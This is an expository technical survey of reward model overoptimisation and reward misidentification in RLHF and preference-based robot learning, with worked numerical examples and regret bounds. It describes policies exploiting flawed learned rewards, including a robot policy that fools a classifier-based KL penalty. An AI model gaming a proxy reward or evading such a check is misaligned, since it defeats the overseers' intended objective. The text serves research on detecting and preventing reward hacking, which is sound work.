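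If the rule holds, raising the peak with more labels quickly becomes very expensive. After a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 1.2 billion to raise the peak by the same amount again if it follows √log M, or 150 million if it follows log M. But the experiment only covers best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy. It involved no policy training or human labels.

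### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on test pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. Their reward models all came from one family and were trained on labels from one source, so they may have differed little except in overall quality.

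More recent comparisons are less encouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward-model accuracy and the trained policy's performance, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different overoptimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025) also reports that scores on existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the quality of the optimised policies.

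A reward model can have high accuracy despite a serious flaw. Suppose it ranks all answers correctly except for one kind of nonsense, which makes up one in 1,000 answers and gets the top score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will be nonsense 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make the nonsense even more common.

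A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still teach badly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on the gaps between them. Here is an invented example, in which the policy writes good and poor answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish:

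| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.99 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.98 | −1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 0 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while Model B ranks only two correctly because it puts gibberish above poor answers. B still trains this policy better, because A gives nearly the same score to the two answers that the policy actually writes.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's answers. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound ten times longer. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agree with the theory. In some cases, a language model did better when trained on a learned reward than on the true reward, because the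 learned reward had more variance.

Low reward variance can slow training, which is a different problem from overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues plot the true reward against distance from the initial policy, so their plots don't show how long the policy takes to travel that distance. A training run of fixed length may end well before the peak if the reward model produces low variance, or pass the peak quickly if the reward model produces high variance but is inaccurate. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that suits one language model may give another almost no signal, and a benchmark that evaluates reward models without the policy cannot detect this.

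The most reliable test of a reward model is to train a language model on it and see how well the language model performs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but consider it prohibitively expensive, so they predict its result from cheaper tasks, such as matching a large set of human preferences. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a reward model's accuracy on test pairs became a better guide to the trained model's performance when the researchers spent a fixed labelling budget on more answers per prompt instead of more prompts.

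*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* compares RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, with RewardMATH, which sets each correct solution against several wrong ones in a similar style. Scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the results of optimisation, while scores on RewardBench correlated only weakly. If correct solutions differ in style from wrong ones, a reward model can score well by recognising the style, and a policy can then learn to imitate it. Kim cautions that the degree of overoptimisation is useful for building a benchmark but shouldn't become its goal.

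### Remedies

*Direct alignment* methods, such as the one Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fit the policy to the preference labels in a single step, without a reward model, but they still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

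Other researchers try to make the reward model harder to exploit. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with features such as length, tone or flattery. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data and policies that rely less on these shortcuts. However, someone has to list the shortcuts beforehand, and a policy may find one that isn't on the list. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, train reward models to cope with transformed inputs, such as reworded text. The resulting language models gave the better answer in up to 59% of comparisons with models trained with a standard reward model, a modest gain over the 50% expected from an even match.

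Reward ensembles penalise answers on which several reward models disagree. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and an exploit 4.0, 0.2 and 0.3. The exploit has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.0, but the ordinary answer has the higher minimum, 0.9 against 0.2, so it wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the idea in Gao's set-up and found that it reduces overoptimisation. But if all three models give the exploit about 4, it wins under the lowest-score rule as well. Models trained on the same labels can easily share an error, and a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

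That leaves the remedy that worked in Atari, which is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for it. Divide a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, and suppose that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up. The true reward then becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The gain over a single round is βd log k. The peak is also k times as far out and k times as high, because every round repeats the first climb in full. In the example with β = 0.3, four rounds would raise the peak from 3.1 to 12.4. Adding rounds can't keep raising the peak like this for long. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short, but they didn't test it.

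Collecting new labels for every round costs money, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model without them. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal activations along with the text of each answer, and retrains a small part of the reward model after every policy update. Compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm using an ordinary reward model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, by 5.2% to 8.0%, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for answer length. The gain on a summarisation task was 6.3%.

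These are useful gains for little extra computing, but unlike continued labelling, R2M builds its new training pairs from the reward model's own scores, marking the highest-scoring answer as preferred over the lowest. If the policy has found an exploit, that exploit is likely to be the highest-scoring answer, so the update would teach the reward model to favour it even more. In Atari, a labeller comparing two clips could prefer the one that the reward model scored lower.

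## Robot arms: an accurate reward that trains failing policies

In language models, a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well the trained policy will do. Working with simulated robot arms, Tien, He and colleagues found in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) that even rewards that ranked new pairs of trajectories very accurately trained policies that failed. The expanded version, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), includes far more labels and more tests of possible causes.

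### Three tasks and 324 trajectories

In the first task, called Reacher, a two-link robot arm has to bring its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. In the second, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth without spilling it. In the third, a robot arm repeatedly scratches an itchy spot on a person's arm. The true reward for each task is the one its developers wrote. For Reacher, this is minus the distance to the target, with a penalty for forceful movements. The feeding reward also rewards food that reaches the mouth, and it penalizes food that falls on the floor and actions that cause discomfort, such as pressing on the person too hard.

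Fitting a reward requires trajectories of varied quality. To produce them, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then had the arm take a random action with probability ε at each step and follow the expert otherwise. They used six values of ε, from 0 (only expert actions) to 1 (only random actions), and higher values gave worse trajectories on average.

The largest dataset had 324 trajectories. A program labeled all 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs, and in each pair it marked the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 pairs for testing.

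The dataset contains less information than you might expect from the number of labels. Error-free labels on every pair only rank the 324 trajectories, which a sorting algorithm could do with fewer than 2,500 comparisons. The trajectories also all mix one expert's behavior with random movement, so probably few of them show a steady arm purposefully doing the wrong thing.

### High accuracy, low success

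Tien and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. They trained another policy on the true reward for the same number of steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
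| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows rule out the possibility that the policies fail because the reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the reward poorly. In Reacher, the failing policy earns 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy that usually reaches the target earns only 3.4. A better algorithm might have found a policy that scores higher still, but maximising this reward would not have led it to the successful one.

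HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, is an example of the algorithm failing. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. The learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, so more careful training would probably have helped. Tien and colleagues think this reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

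Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. In Reacher, the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 while the reward model's test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the reward model was improving.

### The spoon behind the head

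One input to the feeding reward is the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Nearly all the trajectories approach from the front, so this number has the same sign in most of the data. The table below shows why that matters, using invented numbers for the part of the reward that depends on distance.

| Spoon's position | Coordinate | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 | −20 |
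| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm past the mouth | +10 | −10 | +10 |

The correct reward depends on the absolute distance between the spoon and the mouth, so it starts to fall once the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned reward uses the signed distance and keeps rising. The two rewards are the same on every trajectory where the spoon stays in front of the mouth, so labels on those trajectories can't distinguish them. The policy trained on the learned reward moves the spoon into the face and then behind the head.

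Tien and colleagues confirmed this by computing the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input, which shows how the reward changes when that input increases slightly. The gradient of a correct reward would change sign at the mouth, but the learned reward's gradient stayed positive and nearly constant along the whole path. The network could easily have represented the absolute distance, but the labels provided little training signal for learning it.

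The Reacher policy fails differently, by spinning the arm as fast as it can. In the labelled trajectories, states with a high reward tended to have slightly higher angular velocity, and the network learned a small bonus for speed. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per unit of speed and the arm never exceeds a speed of 5 in the labelled data. Speed then adds at most 0.5 to the reward, which barely affects the ranking of trajectories. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gets a bonus of 10 at every step, more than it could gain by reaching the target.

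Both are cases of reward misidentification and lead to reward exploitation when the policy leaves the reference trajectories. The test pairs don't reveal the error because they come from the same mixture of expert and noise as the training pairs. Low error on such data does not guarantee a good policy, even in theory.

### Which inputs the reward model sees

In Reacher, eight of the 13 numbers that describe a state and action, including the angular velocities that led to the spinning, have no effect on the true reward. Removing such distractors generally improved performance, but it didn't help in feeding, because the reward there depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

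An experiment in the 2022 version gave a linear reward only a few hand-picked inputs that correspond directly to the true reward. With 2,000 labels, the resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of runs in feeding and 90.7% in scratching. Adding the raw inputs back made the results worse, even though the network then had strictly more information. Choosing the inputs by hand requires already knowing what the reward depends on, which is much of what the labels were meant to provide.

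Removing a relevant input from the reward model also lowers success. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about food from the learned reward for the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The arm brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward without this information as input still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so only the reward model needed it.

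The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main results, even though both rewards had access to all the relevant inputs. The difference probably comes from a larger reward network, since feeding was the only task where larger networks steadily helped when trained on the full dataset. If so, the failure in feeding is easier to fix than it appears from the main results.

Scratching was the hardest task. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but it failed to learn them even with more labels, a larger network, error-free preferences and no distractors. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the arm had just scratched. Without that input, the learned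 reward's gradients stayed roughly constant over time, even though each measurement's effect on the true reward depends on the others.

### Larger networks and noisy labels

Outside the feeding task, larger reward networks gave no reliable benefit. In Reacher with the full dataset, performance rose at first as network size increased, then dropped below that of the smallest network. With only 780 labels, larger networks tended to do worse.

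Tien and colleagues also simulated a labeller whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. This labeller mostly makes mistakes on pairs with similar rewards, and only about 2.9% of the labels in the largest dataset were wrong. The reward learned from these labels had a test accuracy at least as high as one learned from error-free labels, but the policy trained on it did far worse. Inconsistent choices can in theory reveal the size of the differences in reward, but any such benefit was too small to prevent the drop in performance. Adding more noisy labels seemed to make performance worse, even though the share of mistakes stayed about the same.

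To see what had gone wrong, the researchers measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. Because the result depends on which states are used, they calculated it once on the labelled states and once on the states that agents visited during policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on labelled states | Distance on states visited in policy training |
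|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The first two rows come from the test of network size, and the last two from the test of label noise in feeding. In both tests, the reward model that was closer to the true reward on the labelled states was further from it on the states the policy reached. Anyone choosing a model by its fit to the reference trajectories would have picked the worse one each time.

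### Trying to improve coverage

Different reference trajectories might help if the problem is that policies leave the existing ones. Tien and colleagues tried taking trajectories from an agent at several stages of training instead of from an expert with added noise. In Reacher, the noisy expert's trajectories worked as well or better. In the 2022 version, the robot learned from fewer examples when the demonstrations came from people who were trying to teach it, but the rewards still went wrong.

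Another approach is to penalise the policy for leaving the labelled data. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish labelled states and actions from those visited during policy training, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The policy found behaviour that also fooled the classifier, and performance got even worse. The KL penalty for language models is harder to exploit because it doesn't depend on a separate classifier.

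The researchers also tested the remedy that had worked in Atari, labelling the policy's own behaviour as it trains. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy and had the program compare them with one another and with the original trajectories. They then updated the reward and trained the policy further. Test error stayed very low, but the policy remained poor.

This result is surprising because the new labels cover the behaviour that exploits the reward. Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't isolate the cause. Each correction may have left other errors for the policy to find. The experiment does show that labelling new behaviour isn't always enough, at least with whole trajectories and this schedule.

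### Ripples in a glass of water

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks in which they control the misleading correlation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. An agent trained on that reward can get it by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the correlation involves position or colour and holds in 90% of training environments but not in testing. For example, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training.

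Chen and colleagues try to get more information from a limited number of comparisons. Their algorithm, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the trajectory whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about the reward network's weights.
2. Find its place in the list by comparing it with a few trajectories near the predicted position.
3. Derive labels for it against all the others. If it ranks below A, and A ranks below B, nobody has to compare it with B.

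With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning in all six tasks. In a version of the water task with lava, for instance, it averaged 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method. The evidence is modest, because each average comes from five runs and only one of the six differences has a p-value below 0.05. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with the standard method (p = 0.08). The standard method needed about ten times as many labelled pairs to become as consistent as IMPEC.

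Choosing informative pairs without building the ranked list did not reliably beat the standard method. The ranking can't be a complete solution, since Tien and colleagues had labels for every pair and their rewards still failed. A ranking only helps if some trajectories break the misleading correlation, such as one where the agent stops in the wrong place. IMPEC can make better use of a few such trajectories if the dataset contains them, but it doesn't create new ones.

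### Breaking the correlation in the test set

A test set can reveal misidentification if it breaks the correlation that the reward model relies on. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm handle the larger of two cubes. In the pick-up task, the larger cube was always red during training. The reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 54% when they were swapped. A reward learned from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually favoured the wrong cube after the swap.

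Adding more labels of the same kind again helped little. In a version trained on two tasks together, going from 200 to 2,000 labels per task raised the accuracy with swapped colours from 57% to 69%. Hwang and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a reason to each label, in this case "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space that the reward network uses to represent trajectories. Training then requires the part of the reward along this direction to explain the label, and the rest to be equal for both trajectories. With 1,000 labels per task, accuracy rose to 82%, or to 78% when only a quarter of the labels had reasons.

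A program generated all the reasons, and people's reasons would be less consistent. Still, giving a reason takes little effort, and it addresses why the person preferred one option, which a bare preference leaves open. *Masked IRL* (2025) applies a similar idea to rewards learned from demonstrations. It uses a language model to infer which details of the state matter for an instruction, and trains the reward to ignore the rest. In simulation and on a real robot, it outperformed earlier methods that use language by up to 15%, with up to 4.7 times less data.

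The same kind of error occurs in language models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, the other four always belonged to the same category, such as fruit. The model apparently learned to favour anything that wasn't a fruit, and its accuracy on other categories was often no better than chance. Adding unlabelled examples from the new categories during training largely solved the problem.

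In a separate set of manipulation tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the reward's accuracy under changed conditions and the success of the resulting policies. The comparison covers only a few methods, but it suggests that accuracy can help predict a policy's success when the test pairs break the misleading patterns in the training pairs. Designers may not know which patterns those are. One who suspects that the reward relies on colour can swap the colours, but few would think to test a spoon behind the head.

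### A drawer that stays shut

A program produced all of Tien's labels, but Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, labelled some pairs themselves, without knowing which trajectory had the higher true reward. Their simulated arm has to open a drawer, and it starts with a policy that imitates successful examples and succeeds in 10 out of 10 runs. At every step, a planner generates 256 variations on what this policy would do next, scores them with the learned reward and acts on a weighted average that favours the highest-scoring ones. The method trains no new policy, so the learned reward can only affect how the planner weights these plans.

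The reward model trained on 300 of one author's labels was 97% accurate on held-out pairs, the highest accuracy of any reward model in the study. When the planner gave only slightly more weight to high-scoring plans, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. When the planner strongly favoured the best-scoring plans, the arm failed in all 20, and in a recorded episode it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. The same planner opened the drawer every time with the true reward, so the learned reward caused the failures.

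The author had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to judge. When Bakshi and Bose labeled all 300 pairs with their true order, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs that the author had decided, also in their true order, it never opened. Removing 55 random pairs instead did not have this effect. The planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, so it depends on correct rankings of close pairs, which people find hardest to label. Accuracy on the easy pairs helps little. One reward model fitted to 500 labels generated by a program was 88% accurate, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards of the planner's candidate plans.

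The comparison that exposed the failures in Tien's experiments wouldn't have revealed this one. With the human labels, the learned reward for what the arm actually did fell as the planner favoured high-scoring plans more strongly. Bakshi and Bose interpret this to mean that the plans scored well when the planner chose them, but the arm didn't achieve those scores as the planner kept changing course. With the 500 program-made labels, the learned reward rose while the true reward fell, as in ordinary reward exploitation.

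They therefore recommend testing the reward model on the planner's own candidates. In one method, someone ranks 100 pairs of candidate plans, and the planner relies on the learned reward only as far as it agrees with those rankings. When a program supplied the correct rankings, the drawer opened in every run. When the author who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs, it opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the author and the reward model shared some mistakes. A correction for the many ties raised this to 10 of 10.

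Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. With 500 program-generated labels on existing trajectories, a planner that strongly favoured the best plans earned an average true reward of 504. Using half of the labels on the planner's trajectories instead raised this to 834, or to 975 with an ensemble that penalised disagreement. The ensemble's score beats the original policy's 898 and is close to the result with 2,000 labels on existing trajectories. New labels may have worked better here than in Tien's experiment because the planner stays close to a policy that already succeeds. It can reach far fewer new states than a policy trained from scratch, so a few hundred labels can cover a larger share of them.

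## Why low error on the labelled data does not guarantee a good policy

The rewards learned for the robot arms ranked new trajectories almost perfectly, but the policies trained on those rewards failed. An agent with only three actions can fail in the same way, and the numbers in that case are easy to check.

### Three actions

Suppose an agent chooses once between actions A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and −10. C makes up 0.1% of the labelled data. The reward model is right about A and B but gives C a score of 2, an error of 12. Its average error on the data is only 12 × 0.001 = 0.012. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses C, so it gets a true reward of −10, which is 11 less than it would get from A.

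Now add a KL penalty, with a starting policy that chooses each action as often as it appears in the data.

| Policy | Chooses C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | −1.51 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −9.76 |

A strong penalty keeps C rare while the policy shifts from B to A. As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward collapses. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. In this example, one wrong score is enough to cause it.

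At the penalised optimum, an error of 12 in the score multiplies the odds of choosing C over A by exp(12/β), which is about 160,000 at β = 1 and 10²⁶ at β = 0.2. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting and notes that it can amplify errors in the reward.

### How small the error has to be

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees low *regret*, the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. They consider the worst case over all reward models with a given average error. To compare tasks, they divide the error by the range of the true reward and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. In the example, the error is 0.0011 and the regret is 1.

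Their first result is reassuring. If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, then a low enough error guarantees regret as low as you like. For a single choice, the reason is simple. The agent only picks a worse action if the reward model overrates that action or underrates the best one, and the two errors must add up to at least the loss. If p is the probability of the rarest action in the data, both errors count towards the average with a weight of at least p, so

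$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\text{average error}}{p}$$

In the example, this gives 0.012/0.001 = 12, just above the actual loss of 11. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require an average error below 0.001. Tasks with many steps require a lower error for the same guarantee because errors can add up over the steps.

But p can be extremely small. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 pieces each, so at least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, and nobody could measure an average error that low.

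Their second result is that, for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions that allow high regret. Take a bad policy, and suppose that the states and actions it visits make up less than a share ε of the data. Some reward model then has an error below ε and makes the bad policy optimal. The proof constructs it:

1. Start with the true reward and leave it unchanged everywhere the bad policy never goes.
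2. For the states and actions that the bad policy visits, set the learned reward to the highest true reward found anywhere. This changes each value by at most the full range, so the scaled average error is at most the share of the data in which these states and actions appear, which is less than ε.
3. The bad policy now earns the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher. If another policy ties with it, a tiny bonus breaks the tie.

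Changing the data doesn't always help. Suppose that a task has 1,000 bad policies, no two of which visit the same state and action. However the researcher collects the data, at least one of these policies will visit only states and actions that make up 0.1% of the data or less. A reward model with an error just above 0.1% could then make that policy optimal. A robot arm with several joints probably has far more than 1,000 ways of doing the wrong thing.

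### What a penalty can guarantee

Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain with a KL penalty. Suppose the policy gives one answer to each prompt and the labelled answers come from the starting policy, as is common with language models. Then, for any fixed penalty strength, a reward model with low average error can still lead to high regret if each prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy gives rarely enough.

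The three-action example shows why rarity matters. The table below gives the score C would need for the trained policy to choose it 90% of the time at β = 1, where the penalty worked well before.

| Starting probability of C | Score needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.7 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 1 million | 16.6 | 0.000027 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 23.5 | 0.000000034 |

When C becomes 1,000 times rarer, the score it needs rises by only 6.9, so the average error falls almost 1,000-fold. A test on the starting policy's answers would hardly detect such an error. Capping the scores helps because, if they all lie between 0 and 2, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(2/β), or 7.4 at β = 1.

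*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound that covers cases between these extremes. Here regret means the shortfall in the penalised objective, which is the true reward minus β times the KL divergence. In the notation used so far,

$$\text{penalised regret}\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\times\text{coverage factor}\times\text{variance of the reward error}$$

The variance is taken over the labelled data. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an action's probability under a trained policy and its probability in the data, across policies trained on the learned reward, the true reward and every blend of the two. In the example, at β = 1 the bound is 0.28 and the actual penalised regret is 0.04. At β = 0.2, the bound is 82 and the actual penalised regret is 2.7. The bound is loose, but it shows that weakening the penalty is risky because it increases 1/β and lets the policy move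 further from the data.

Another way to see the role of coverage is to ask how wrong the reward model can be about the trained policy as a whole. Write D for the data distribution and π for the trained policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-r]\right|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(\pi/D)^2\right]}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(\hat r-r)^2\right]}$$

The second factor is the typical error on the data, which the first can magnify. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the same two factors and describes the first as an amplification factor. For a policy that always chooses C, multiplying the typical error of 0.38 by the amplification factor of 31.6 gives 12, which is the reward model's error on C.

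A limit on KL divergence does little to restrict this amplification. A policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of only 6.9 from the starting policy, although it chooses C 1,000 times as often. For this reason, one analysis in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) also assumes that the data cover every policy within a given KL divergence of the starting one.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a penalty that includes the *chi-squared divergence*, ½(Σπ²/π₀ − 1), where π₀ is the starting policy. Because π is squared, the penalty becomes very large if the policy often chooses an action that is rare under π₀. In the three-action example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.2 keeps the probability of C at 0.7%, compared with 23% for the KL penalty. The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, but chi-squared also gives a higher true reward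 when each uses its best β, about 0.96 compared with 0.75.

Unlike a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty does not become easier to overcome as C gets rarer. For the policy to choose C half the time, C's score must be roughly β/(2p), where p is now C's starting probability. This contributes about β/2 to the average error however small p is. However, the chi-squared penalty also makes it harder for the policy to adopt a rare action that really is good.

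### Why preference labels don't remove the problem

The errors discussed so far are in the reward itself, but preference learning only tests whether the reward model predicts people's choices. Fluri and colleagues show that their negative results also hold when error is measured on those predictions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a change in the difference between two scores changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter as much, so a reward model with a low average error also predicts choices well. In the three-action example, the model's predicted probabilities are off by 0.0016 on average, even though it wrongly ranks C as the best action.

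A reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still greatly misestimate how bad a rare disaster is, because preferences provide little information about the size of a large reward gap. If one trajectory is better by 10, people choose it 99.995% of the time, and if it is better by 15, they choose it 99.99997% of the time. Almost no realistic dataset would have enough labels to distinguish these two cases.

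More labels may not improve the policy if they all go to the wrong pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear functions of known features. It proves that the fitted reward converges to the true one when the error is measured on the labelled comparisons. It also constructs a four-action problem in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best policy, for any number of labels above one.

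For a simpler example, suppose that A, B and C now have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and that all the labels compare A with B except one, which compares B with C. Because the gap between B and C is only 1, the person has a 27% chance of picking C by mistake. If they do, the best fit to that label puts C as far above B as the model's limits allow, so the agent chooses C and gets 2 less reward than it would from A. Adding a million more comparisons of A with B would not change this.

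### Planning for the worst reward consistent with the labels

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a guarantee from a fixed set of labels by changing how the agent uses the reward. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a reward to the labels in the usual way.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best fit.
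3. Give each policy the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to it, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

In the original three-action example, the few labels on C might be consistent with any reward from −12 to 2, while A's reward must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The agent chooses A because its worst case is 0.9, compared with −12 for C. It avoids C because the data allow C to be bad, even if it doesn't know that C is bad.

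Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the method measures each policy's value relative to a *reference distribution* of trajectories, μ_ref. μ_ref is usually one of the two distributions, μ₀ and μ₁, that supplied the labelled pairs. Otherwise, adding a constant to a reward function would change the worst case but not the function's fit to the labels.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover a *target policy*, the one that the agent should match. Write r\* for the true reward. For a pair of trajectories, the error that a candidate reward r makes about the difference between them is

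$$\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)=[r^*(\tau^0)-r^*(\tau^1)]-[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)]$$

Zhan and colleagues define the *coverage coefficient* as

$$C=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\text{target}},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}[\Delta_r^2]}}\right\}$$

The numerator is how much r underrates the target policy relative to the reference distribution, and the denominator is r's typical error on the labelled pairs. The coefficient is large if a reward function can fit the labelled pairs well and still badly underrate the target. With N labelled pairs, the bound is

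$$J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)\le C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here J is a policy's average true reward, π̂ is the policy the method returns, and c is a constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The quantity log 𝒩 measures how flexible the class of reward functions is, and κ is large when people's choices are nearly certain.

If any function counts as a possible reward and the pairs come from the data at random, the coverage coefficient in the three-action example is 0.71 when the target policy always takes A and 22.3 when it always takes C. The number of labels needed grows with the square of this coefficient, so matching the policy that always takes C would need about 1,000 times as many labels as matching the one that always takes A. The agent doesn't need those extra labels because it only has to match the best policy, which takes A.

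The proof explains why covering the target is enough. Call the lowest value in step 3 a policy's cautious value. With high probability, the true reward is among the functions that the method keeps, so:

- The chosen policy's true value is at least its cautious value, because the true reward is one of the cases that the minimum considers.
- The chosen policy's cautious value is at least the target's, because the method chose the policy with the highest one.
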